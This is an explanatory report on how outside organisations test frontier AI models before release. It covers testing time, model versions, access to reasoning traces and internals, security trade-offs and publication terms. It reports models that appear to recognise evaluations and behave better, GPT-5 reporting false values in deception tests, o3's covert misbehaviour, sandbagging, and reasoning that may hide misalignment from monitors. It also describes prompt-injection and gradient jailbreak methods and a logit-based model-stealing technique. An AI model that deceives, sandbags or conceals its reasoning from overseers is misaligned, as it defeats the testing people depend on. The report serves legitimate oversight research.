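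Although Opus 4.6 voiced less suspicion, it could still often distinguish evaluations from other conversations. When UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it picked correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Some of the good behavior in UK AISI's three days of testing may have occurred because the model recognized the tests without mentioning it.

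Apollo faced the same combination with GPT-6 Astra seven months later. Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, and in 50.6% at the highest. This time Apollo published results, including findings about the falsified data. It cautioned that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given this awareness and the limited testing window. Readers got more information than they had about Opus 4.6, but little more evidence about whether the model was aligned.

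### The 2025 reports of shortened testing at OpenAI

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". Both articles link the cuts to OpenAI's race against competitors, as does Semafor's headline, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025).

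When another reporter asked about the story the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated policy for managing severe risks from its models, the Preparedness Framework, which does not establish how many days testers had.

The published testing periods partly support the newspaper's story. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, less than two months before the article. But METR had also had only about six days with o1-preview in September 2024, so OpenAI was already giving testers very short periods at least seven months before the article. METR had at least 15 days with o3, which OpenAI released five days after the article. The newspaper's sources could still be right about other testers, since OpenAI may not have given every outside group the same amount of time.

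GPT-4's six months of testing covered a whole programme, with many people joining and leaving, whereas the week was the time one organisation had with one model. Testing time at OpenAI had very probably shrunk, but the ratio of six months to a few days overstates how much any single tester lost.

### The reasons developers have given

Developers seldom explain the length of a testing window. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that its arrangement with outside testers involved "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround", but did not say why. Anthropic and Apollo did not explain in their joint statement on Opus 4.6 why Apollo's access began when it did, and OpenAI gave no reason for Apollo's three days with Astra.

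Charnock and colleagues infer that short testing periods help developers meet release deadlines and reduce demands on their staff. This fits the cases in which a tester received a model only days before launch.

UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and neither the institute nor Anthropic has disclosed why. At launch, Anthropic limited the model to selected US organisations because of its abilities in hacking and biology. That limit alone doesn't seem to explain the lack of access, because Anthropic had also restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected US organisations, and UK AISI was still able to test it.

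## Which versions of a model testers receive

Testers often examine a different version of a model from the one customers get. It may be an earlier checkpoint, and the developer may have switched off some of its safeguards. An early checkpoint can be weaker than the finished product, and a model with all its safeguards on may refuse requests that would reveal its capabilities.

Refusals made it hard for SecureBio to compare models on questions about dangerous human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets seven of the other ten right, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, and the questions it answered may have been the easier ones.

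### What each version can show

Developers mostly stop models from helping with harmful requests by training them to refuse and by adding separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. If a developer turns off only the filters, the model can still refuse.

A helpful-only model has neither safeguard. Developers make one through post-training, the later training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A helpful-only model is therefore a separately trained variant of the released model, and the two may differ in other ways. A careful tester would check that they perform about equally well on harmless tasks.

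A base model is a text predictor that has not yet gone through post-training. It has not been trained to refuse requests, but it also follows instructions poorly, so its failure at a task is weak evidence that the finished model would fail too.

| Version | What it can help a tester find out | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Released system | What customers can get from the product, including by jailbreaking it | What the model could do without safeguards |
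| Filters off | How well the model's own refusal training works | Abilities the model still refuses to use, and how safe the full product is |
| Helpful-only | What an attacker could do after defeating every safeguard | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
| Base model | Which abilities and habits come from the first stage of training | How the finished assistant behaves |
| Model the tester can fine-tune | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities or removes safeguards | What people without fine-tuning access can do |

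A tester who receives only one of these versions may be unable to determine either how dangerous the model could be or how safe the product is. OpenAI switched off the biological filters on GPT-5.5 for SecureBio but left the refusal training in place. The model refused often on most of the nine tasks in a protein design test, and SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few runs without a refusal. Two of SecureBio's experts also had trouble judging how much the model knew about their fields.

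Some refusals were partial. The model would decline a task, suggest a safer alternative, and then solve part of the original task while working on the alternative. SecureBio would understate what the model could do if it counted all of these runs as failures, and would lose some evidence if it excluded them.

SecureBio couldn't judge how safe GPT-5.5 was as a product. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 in one test, but only the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of filters.

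Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra also used different versions. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested a checkpoint with safeguards on by hiding malicious instructions in material the agent would read while working. OpenAI reports that when Gray Swan made 15 attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

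UK AISI, by contrast, tested models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It asked them to break into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

UK AISI tested the three models under the same conditions, so it could compare their abilities fairly, but it warned that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Gray Swan's result doesn't show this either, because Gray Swan measured whether outsiders could hijack the agent, not whether a customer could get it to attack a network. To find that out, a tester would have to repeat UK AISI's test on the product as sold.

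### Early checkpoints and the finished product

Two checkpoints with the same product name can perform quite differently. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint later completed it in 6 of 10.

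With so few attempts, two equally capable models would show a gap that large about a quarter of the time. In a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, the newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had succeeded at all, so this result is better evidence that the checkpoint had improved.

ARC had a similar experience with GPT-4 in 2023, when the launch version completed a few tasks that the early one had not. A later checkpoint could also be less dangerous than an early one if the developer adds safety training near the end. So a tester can't assume that results from an early version will always understate, or always overstate, the danger of the final one.

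Testers still have a good reason to accept early checkpoints, because the final version may exist for only a few days before launch. In October 2024, UK AISI was considering testing mostly on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and similar enough to the final version. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* called the definition of "similar enough" an open scientific question.

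It also matters who repeats the tests on the final version. UK AISI repeated its own tests on the final version of Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute, outside organisations gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them on both the checkpoints and the final version. This is better than no check, but the company being examined carries out the last step.

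Even a test of the exact version released at launch can go out of date if the developer later updates the model. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that the scores it reports there for older models may come from later versions than the ones it evaluated at launch.

Test results also depend on the software around a model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its own agent harness, the program that gives a model tools and passes it instructions. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, its coding agent. METR cautions that the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, and in this case cheating greatly changed the estimate of the model's ability. A customer who uses the same checkpoint through Codex might therefore see different behavior.

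### Who received which version

In October 2024, UK AISI said it needed a helpful-only model alongside the version the company would deploy, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an API. It also asked for regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, enough time for a rigorous evaluation, and protection for its test methods, such as a guarantee that the company would not log its queries.

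As of November 2025, OpenAI's policy was to give outside testers models "intended to be public or production-ready" by default. It would provide more access, including to helpful-only models, when an evaluation required it. This was narrower than UK AISI's request, because testers first had to persuade OpenAI that the extra access was necessary.

OpenAI did provide such access for GPT-5. Organisations working on biology and hacking tested the model with and without safety measures. A panel of biology experts also used a helpful-only model to test their own scenarios, for GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. They scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

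The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked developers for the highest level of access that any outside tester had. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai each reported a "helpful-only or base" model. The survey put both types in one category, so readers can't tell which one testers had. Google DeepMind reported access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters off, but its testers may still have met the same kind of refusals as SecureBio.

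These are the companies' own answers, and each describes only the best access anyone received. For Anthropic, the institute recorded that outsiders had early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it did not record which safeguards were on. Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 in its own tests of dangerous abilities, so it had such a version to share. It is unclear whether any outsider used it.

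In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, though direct competitors, tested each other's models, and each turned off some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI described this as common practice for tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, so the exchange required much less trust than early access to an unreleased model would have.

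| Model and year | Outside tester | Version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | ARC | Several early versions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed groups | Preview with filters off |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Unnamed groups | Helpful-only or base |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Several groups | Early checkpoints and launch candidates, some helpful-only or base |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai), 2025 | A Chinese state academy and possibly others | Helpful-only or base |
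| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Early snapshots, safeguards not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | UK AISI and Apollo | Early snapshots, with a later check of the final model by UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints, biological filters off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
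| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Apollo | Near-final version |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Gray Swan | Checkpoint with safeguards on |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber safeguards off |

METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best that any tester has described publicly. Its results applied to the model OpenAI was about to release, and it could compare that model with the railfree version. But METR does not say whether OpenAI had removed only the filters from the railfree version or the refusal training too. It also does not say which version produced its estimates of the model's ability.

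METR had direct access to both versions, but its own measurements were so uncertain that it still relied partly on benchmark scores OpenAI shared when it judged that the model was not far ahead of others.

UK AISI's terms for its December 2026 test are less clear. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the models as having "cyber safeguards disabled", which could mean that OpenAI turned off filters, reduced refusal training for hacking, or both. The Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, so refusals evidently didn't stop them.

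The EU's Code of Practice lists model versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented" among its examples of adequate access for outside evaluators. A developer that signed the Code and offered only the finished product would have to explain why that was enough.

### Fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning seems to be the part of UK AISI's 2024 request that developers are least willing to grant. The Future of Life Institute's survey records no fine-tuning access for any tester, even though it asked about the highest level of access. Neither METR's list for GPT-5.6 Sol nor SecureBio's account of GPT-5.5 mentions it. In these accounts, no outside tester could fine-tune a closed frontier model on better terms than an ordinary customer. Government institutes could have such access under arrangements they haven't disclosed.

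Where a company sells fine-tuning as a service, testers can use it to check how a customer could change the model. But the company may filter the training data, as Anthropic's policy in 2025 required. The service is also usually of little use before a launch, unless the company gives testers early access. UK AISI listed opening a fine-tuning API among the changes that could justify retesting a model after release, since it gives users a new way to bring out the model's abilities.

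Outsiders may instead get to review a lab's own tests, as they did with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the model in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see whether an attacker could bring it to the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks and shared records of the model's test runs, but did not have them repeat the work. METR took part and later published a summary of its recommendations.

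OpenAI changed its final fine-tuning process in response to the reviewers' comments, and it published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. But a reviewer who reads about an experiment can miss errors that would show up only when someone else runs it.

OpenAI explained that such large experiments need infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside major AI companies. This is more convincing than a security explanation would have been, because OpenAI was about to publish the weights. It had no need to protect them from theft, and attackers would soon be able to fine-tune the model themselves. But OpenAI's explanation is a weaker reason to refuse a well-funded government institute, and it doesn't rule out smaller fine-tuning experiments.

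Testers could at least fine-tune gpt-oss for themselves once OpenAI released it. With a closed model, they depend on the company's permission indefinitely.

### The security case against each version

The case against giving testers a model with its safeguards on is fairly weak, because they can do little with it that customers won't soon be able to do. A leak could still reveal the company's plans or the model's abilities to competitors.

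Turning off filters or providing a helpful-only model through an API does not expose the model's weights. But anyone who obtains a tester's API key can get help that the public product would refuse. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. If the key had given access to a helpful-only model, they could have used that model to help with an attack.

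A developer cannot recall stolen weights, but it can cancel a stolen key, so the harm a thief does with a key depends on how soon someone notices the theft. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview kept their access for about two weeks, which would be a long time for an attacker to have a helpful-only model.

UK AISI also asks companies not to store testers' queries, because a company that has seen a secret test could train its next model to pass it. But a company that keeps no records has less evidence for spotting a thief. The company could monitor queries as they arrive and delete them afterwards, or the tester could keep its own logs. Either would protect the test better than ordinary logging, but would take more work.

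A model without safeguards can also do harm when nobody intends to misuse it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for testing when its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident. This is a strong argument for testing such models only in well-sealed environments, but it applies to the developer's own staff as much as to outsiders. It therefore doesn't justify excluding outsiders who can meet the same standard.

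A base model also lacks refusals, but it is harder for an attacker to use. A company may worry more about the commercial risk that the model's raw text would give competitors clues about the training data.

Fine-tuning carries the greatest risk of misuse. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that evaluators' work might produce systems more dangerous than the ones they started with. A tester who trains away a model's refusals has made such a system, and the training data could show others how to do the same through a public fine-tuning service. The developer can reduce these risks by limiting who can query the altered model and deleting it afterwards, though that takes staff time.

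These arguments are weaker when the tester has good security of its own. UK AISI hires or assigns specialists to attack its systems, restricts each project to named staff, and gives both companies and tests code names.

### Whether these versions became rarer

OpenAI seems to have given at least some testers more access to versions with fewer safeguards since 2023. ARC's evaluators had to edit GPT-4's answers to get around its refusals. By 2025 some testers had helpful-only or base models, and in 2026 METR had a railfree version.

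After OpenAI tightened security in August 2026, including by encrypting Astra's weights, Apollo still tested a near-final version of the model before its September launch. In December, UK AISI published results from testing Astra with its cyber safeguards off, but the report doesn't show that the institute had that version before launch. Encrypting stored weights doesn't stop a company from running a model for testers through an API, so continued access is to be expected.

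The trend also differs between testers. OpenAI gave its own panel of biology experts a helpful-only model in 2025, but SecureBio had to work with refusals in April 2026. Neither organisation has explained the difference. OpenAI may have become more cautious, or it may have wanted SecureBio to study a version closer to the product. The two groups also had different roles, with the panel answering surveys for OpenAI's assessment and SecureBio publishing its own report.

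Anthropic's record has too little detail to show a trend, because the company has often described the versions it gave outside testers only as snapshots. In 2026, however, it paused external cyber tests, which kept cyber testers from unreleased models for a time.

There is little evidence that testers ever had fine-tuning access, so there is no sign that it has declined. ARC did not have it in 2023, before UK AISI requested it. Tighter security may since have made developers less willing to grant that request, but it didn't take away access that these testers already had.

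## Access to reasoning, model internals and company information

Even a tester with the right version of a model may see only its answers, not the reasoning that many models write out first or the intermediate numbers that models compute for every word. OpenAI has let some testers read the reasoning since 2025. But no account published by mid-2026 appears to describe an outside tester examining the intermediate numbers of a closed frontier model (one whose weights the developer keeps private).

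### How testers came to read hidden reasoning

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives the reasons as "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". OpenAI hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user. That works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning to follow its policies. Because the reasoning lacked that training, OpenAI didn't want customers to see it.

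OpenAI did not mention theft of weights. Competitive advantage is a commercial reason, and probably a strong one, because a rival could train its own model on the raw reasoning. But showing the reasoning to testers bound by a non-disclosure agreement poses much less commercial risk than showing it to the general public. The wish to monitor reasoning is also a reason to let testers read it.

METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 11 months after o1-preview. OpenAI provides traces where testers need them to assess deception, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or evaluation awareness (a model recognizing that it is being tested), so testers with other purposes may not get them.

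METR and Apollo gained this access in the same summer that the Financial Times reported tighter secrecy among OpenAI's own staff, and METR still had it for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI therefore let testers see more of its models' reasoning while it was tightening security.

### What the traces add to a test

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task, so a tester who saw only the answers would have found little to worry about. But in 52% of these samples and 0% of the comparison samples, the reasoning traces showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the good scores harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well because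 it recognized the test.

Reasoning traces can also help explain bad behavior. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which the model had a goal and an opportunity to report a false value. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, or 21% when Apollo emphasized the goal more strongly. Apollo could have counted the false reports without the traces, but the traces showed that, under the stronger instruction, GPT-5 typically reasoned explicitly that its assigned goal took priority. This makes an honest mistake an unlikely explanation.

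Testers can learn more if they can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed passages in which the model o3 speculated about being in a test, then let it continue. The rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such passages instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment shows that suspicion of being tested affects the model's behavior, whereas a tester who could read but not edit the reasoning would see only that suspicion and good behavior tend to occur together.

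OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. This depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR objected that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, though it thought this unlikely. In a later review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning.

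Training can also teach a model to write more innocent-looking reasoning. METR found no sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning traces, but it called its evidence weak and relied on OpenAI's assurance that training had not pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Outsiders who can read every trace may still not know how training affected them.

METR expects this problem to grow. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says it can't rule this out through ordinary pre-release testing and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

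### What log-probabilities, activations and gradients reveal

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the log-probability of word i is zᵢ − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …). Testers who can see log-probabilities can measure some behavior much more precisely.

If a model picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, a tester who asks 100 times will estimate that rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point would take 2,100 attempts. A tester who can see log-probabilities can read the 30% from a single query. The advantage is smaller when the model reasons before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it produces in that attempt, and the tester has to average over many reasoning traces.

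Activations are the numbers a model computes in each of its layers as it processes text. To look for evaluation awareness, a tester could record activations on prompts that resemble tests and on prompts that resemble ordinary use, then subtract the ordinary-use average from the test average to get a direction, v. For a new prompt with activations h, a high dot product v·h suggests that the model is representing the situation as a test. This kind of detector, called a probe, can mislead, for instance if the test prompts were longer than the others and the probe picked up their length.

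A tester who can also change activations can check for this by "steering" the model and seeing whether it behaves differently. Steering replaces h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change. When Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness this way in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misaligned behavior became more common.

Gradients show how a small change in any of the model's numbers would affect its output. A tester looking for a jailbreak can use them to estimate the effects of thousands of prompt changes at once and find those that would most increase the probability of a compliant answer. With log-probabilities alone, the tester would have to try the changes one by one. Testers can also use gradients to push the model's activations towards harmful behavior. Customers of a closed model can't alter its activations, so a success this way is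 better evidence of what the model is capable of than of how the product will behave.

### Three access levels, and where real tests fall

Charnock and colleagues defined three access levels that combine these methods with company information and testing time. They matched the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The match is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change as practice changes.

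| Level | Access to the model | Company information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks words, filter responses | Also detailed methods of internal tests, and settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
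| AL3 | Also full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, and fine-tuning towards any objective | Also detailed training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to AL1, and none of the access it lists belongs to AL2. Apollo had similar access when it tested GPT-5, including reasoning traces and a helpful-only version. It had more in its o3 project, where it could edit the model's reasoning, which none of the three levels includes. UK AISI and CAISI have had part of the access in AL2, testing several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards with access to filter scores and documented weaknesses.

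Most of these tests would not meet even AL1 if the time requirement counted. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given testers more than 20 business days, though xAI's survey answer about Grok 4 suggests that xAI has.

AL2 is also less established than the phrase "state of the art" suggests. Charnock and colleagues assembled it from features that companies had offered at different times, including publicly available fine-tuning. They do not name a tester who had all of these features for an unreleased model.

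Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels but place raw reasoning traces at AL2, so METR's test of Sol would rank higher on their version. A developer that promises "AL1 access" could therefore be offering tests with or without the traces.

The company information that testers receive is mostly at AL1 too. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. Such statements can alert testers to a serious mistake, but don't let them check the company's own work. METR had more to examine when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in 2026. It received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

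### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research called for white-box testing as early as April 2024, when it presented the paper by Casper and colleagues. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, which Apollo wrote with the auditing institute AVERI in May 2026, makes a more specific argument about tests for loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

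A deceptive model that recognizes a test for deception has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Reading its reasoning traces helps only if the model writes down its suspicion. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, Anthropic found unstated evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Apollo concludes that testers need access to activations as well as reasoning traces, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards.

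Apollo also says that if a company's own staff used a method in their tests, outside testers should get equivalent access unless the company can show that the testers don't need it. Apollo would like regulators to treat this level of access as the state of the art for loss-of-control tests. Charnock and colleagues classify white-box access as beyond the state of the art because outsiders had not yet tried it on closed models.

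Apollo goes too far when it says testers must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Even after Apollo inserted suspicious reasoning into o3's traces, the model misbehaved covertly in 18.6% of cases, so a black-box test would still have caught it. A finding of bad behavior remains good evidence however the tester obtained it. Apollo's argument is much stronger for tests that find no bad behavior, because a well-behaved model and one that has detected the test can give the same answers. Those are also the results a company most wants to cite when launching a model. Apollo has a professional interest in this argument because it carries out such tests for developers.

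One of Apollo's requests would expose very little of the model. A company that has built its own steering tool could let testers switch it on through an API and see only the resulting answers, not the model's activations. Testers could then check whether the model behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested. They would have to trust that the tool suppresses evaluation awareness without damaging something else, such as the model's safety training.

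Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models. Apollo was still asking for it in May, and the examples it gave of steering and probes came from Anthropic's tests of Anthropic's own models. METR's list of what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol in June does not include activations or gradients. Government institutes could have had white-box access without disclosing it, and Anthropic's October plan to embed independent evaluators could lead to such access. Outsiders have the skills to use it, because they already apply white-box methods to models with downloadable weights.

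### How strong the security objection is

Several authors say that developers withhold deep access to protect their models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne write in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that the tension between access and system security makes many companies hesitant to grant access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* attributes this reluctance to the risk of exposing trade secrets, which is at least partly a commercial concern.

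Hurel and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to map the risks. Their access-risk matrix rates each kind of access by how much it could contribute to each kind of harm. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. The ratings most relevant to testers are these:

| Type of access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
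| Querying the model | Medium | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | High |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High |

The authors rate changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, and querying the model and seeing test results as the least risky. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their examples of harm are real, but many, such as a criminal chatbot built on a freely available model, did not involve safety testers.

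The ratings also don't measure how much risk a tester adds. Querying is rated "high" for bypassing safeguards, but anyone can try that once the product is on sale. The category of changing internals covers both planting a hidden backdoor and fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues include in AL2 and consider unlikely to pose significant security risks. A tester who fine-tunes a separate copy through an API can't plant anything in the version customers use.

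The matrix is therefore useful for choosing precautions, but it is weak support for Hurel and colleagues' claim that security concerns lead developers to restrict access. They name no developer that refused a particular request for this reason. Google, which funded the paper, and the workshop participants from frontier labs had an interest in how it explained their companies' restrictions. This doesn't seem to have made Hurel and colleagues sympathetic to restrictions, since they recommend that security concerns should not impede safety-critical testing. The study leaves out access by government regulators and law enforcement, so its findings may not apply to a regulator with legal powers and its own secure facilities.

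Log-probabilities are a good test of the objection because researchers have shown what outsiders can learn from them. Charnock and colleagues base their warning about leaked architecture on *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out hidden details of commercial models from their outputs.

Just before picking a word, a model computes a list of d numbers, h, where d is the model's "hidden dimension", or width. It multiplies h by a large matrix W to get z = Wh, a list of scores for every word in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 words and d is 8,000, each list of scores has 100,000 entries but is a combination of only 8,000 columns of W. Once someone has collected the full lists for about 8,000 varied prompts, every further list will be a combination of earlier ones, and the number of lists needed to reach that point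 reveals d. Using log-probabilities instead of raw scores adds at most one to the count.

A competitor would like to know a model's width, but nobody can run a model with that information alone. The same calculation also recovers something about W, but W is only the last step of the model. The leak is real, but it mainly exposes a commercial secret. A developer can prevent much of it with little inconvenience to the tester. For multiple-choice questions, the tester needs the probabilities of perhaps four answers. If the company returns only those four, always for the same words, each list has just four entries and reveals nothing about a width of 8,000.

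The objection is stronger for access to activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that people with this access could reconstruct internal parameters and, in some cases, weights. Gradients also make it easier to find jailbreaks that might work on the public product. These are good reasons to control how testers use such access and what they take away, but whether they justify refusing it entirely depends on how well the available protections work.

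### Protections for deeper access

Controlled interfaces are the protection with the clearest record of use. METR read Sol's raw traces through one such interface, an API. A company could offer log-probabilities or probes the same way, by running the calculation on its own machines and returning only the result. Hurel and colleagues add measures familiar to most security teams, such as hardware login keys, session logs and accounts that expire automatically.

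A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that hides data even from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. A tester could analyze a model in an enclave without being able to copy it, and the company could not read the tester's questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne stress that protecting testers, which people often overlook, matters as much as protecting companies.

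Enclaves for deep tests of frontier models are still mostly a proposal. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the underlying hardware technology as ready for production, but the layer that would give testers useful signals without the raw parameters still needs building and testing. The paper proposes a small pilot facility. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time, and privacy tools in general must become more efficient at large computations.

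On-site work needs less new technology. Other industries let inspectors read sensitive documents in supervised rooms, with background checks and escorts. An AI company could similarly lend a tester a company computer and check any results before the tester takes them out of the building. At least one company, Anthropic, has given an outsider access to sensitive systems, when it let METR spend three weeks attacking its agent monitoring.

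Testers can also make it safer for companies to share information with them. METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to accessible only by a few people inside the organization. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can query it or see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They work in a private copy of METR's code for each evaluation. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

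METR also limits logins to approved devices and requires phishing-resistant keys. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of its security controls at one point in time but not how well they work over a longer period. The theft of a METR API key in 2026 shows these measures can fail, though the damage was small.

There is little public evidence about what these measures cost, and METR gives no figures for its own. To save developers' staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest following common standards, which would shorten negotiations, and appointing one person to coordinate each test. The cost seems manageable for a company with thousands of employees if it works with a few trusted testers, but less so if dozens of organizations asked for white-box access before every launch.

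## What testers may publish

Outside testers usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they test an unreleased model. The company shows them more than it shows the public, and in return it gets some control over what they publish.

### Contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with testers. One excerpt lets testers publish their results as research for non-commercial purposes if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing. Confidential information includes anything they create or discover with a model version that the public still can't use on the planned publication date. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too.

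This definition gives OpenAI lasting control over some of the most informative tests. Once a model is on sale, results from the released version are no longer confidential. But OpenAI doesn't sell helpful-only models and may never release an early checkpoint, so results from those versions stay confidential after launch. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a newer model will usually have replaced the tested one.

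The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court order requires. They contain no exception for a tester who wants to warn the public about a serious danger, though the full agreements may have one.

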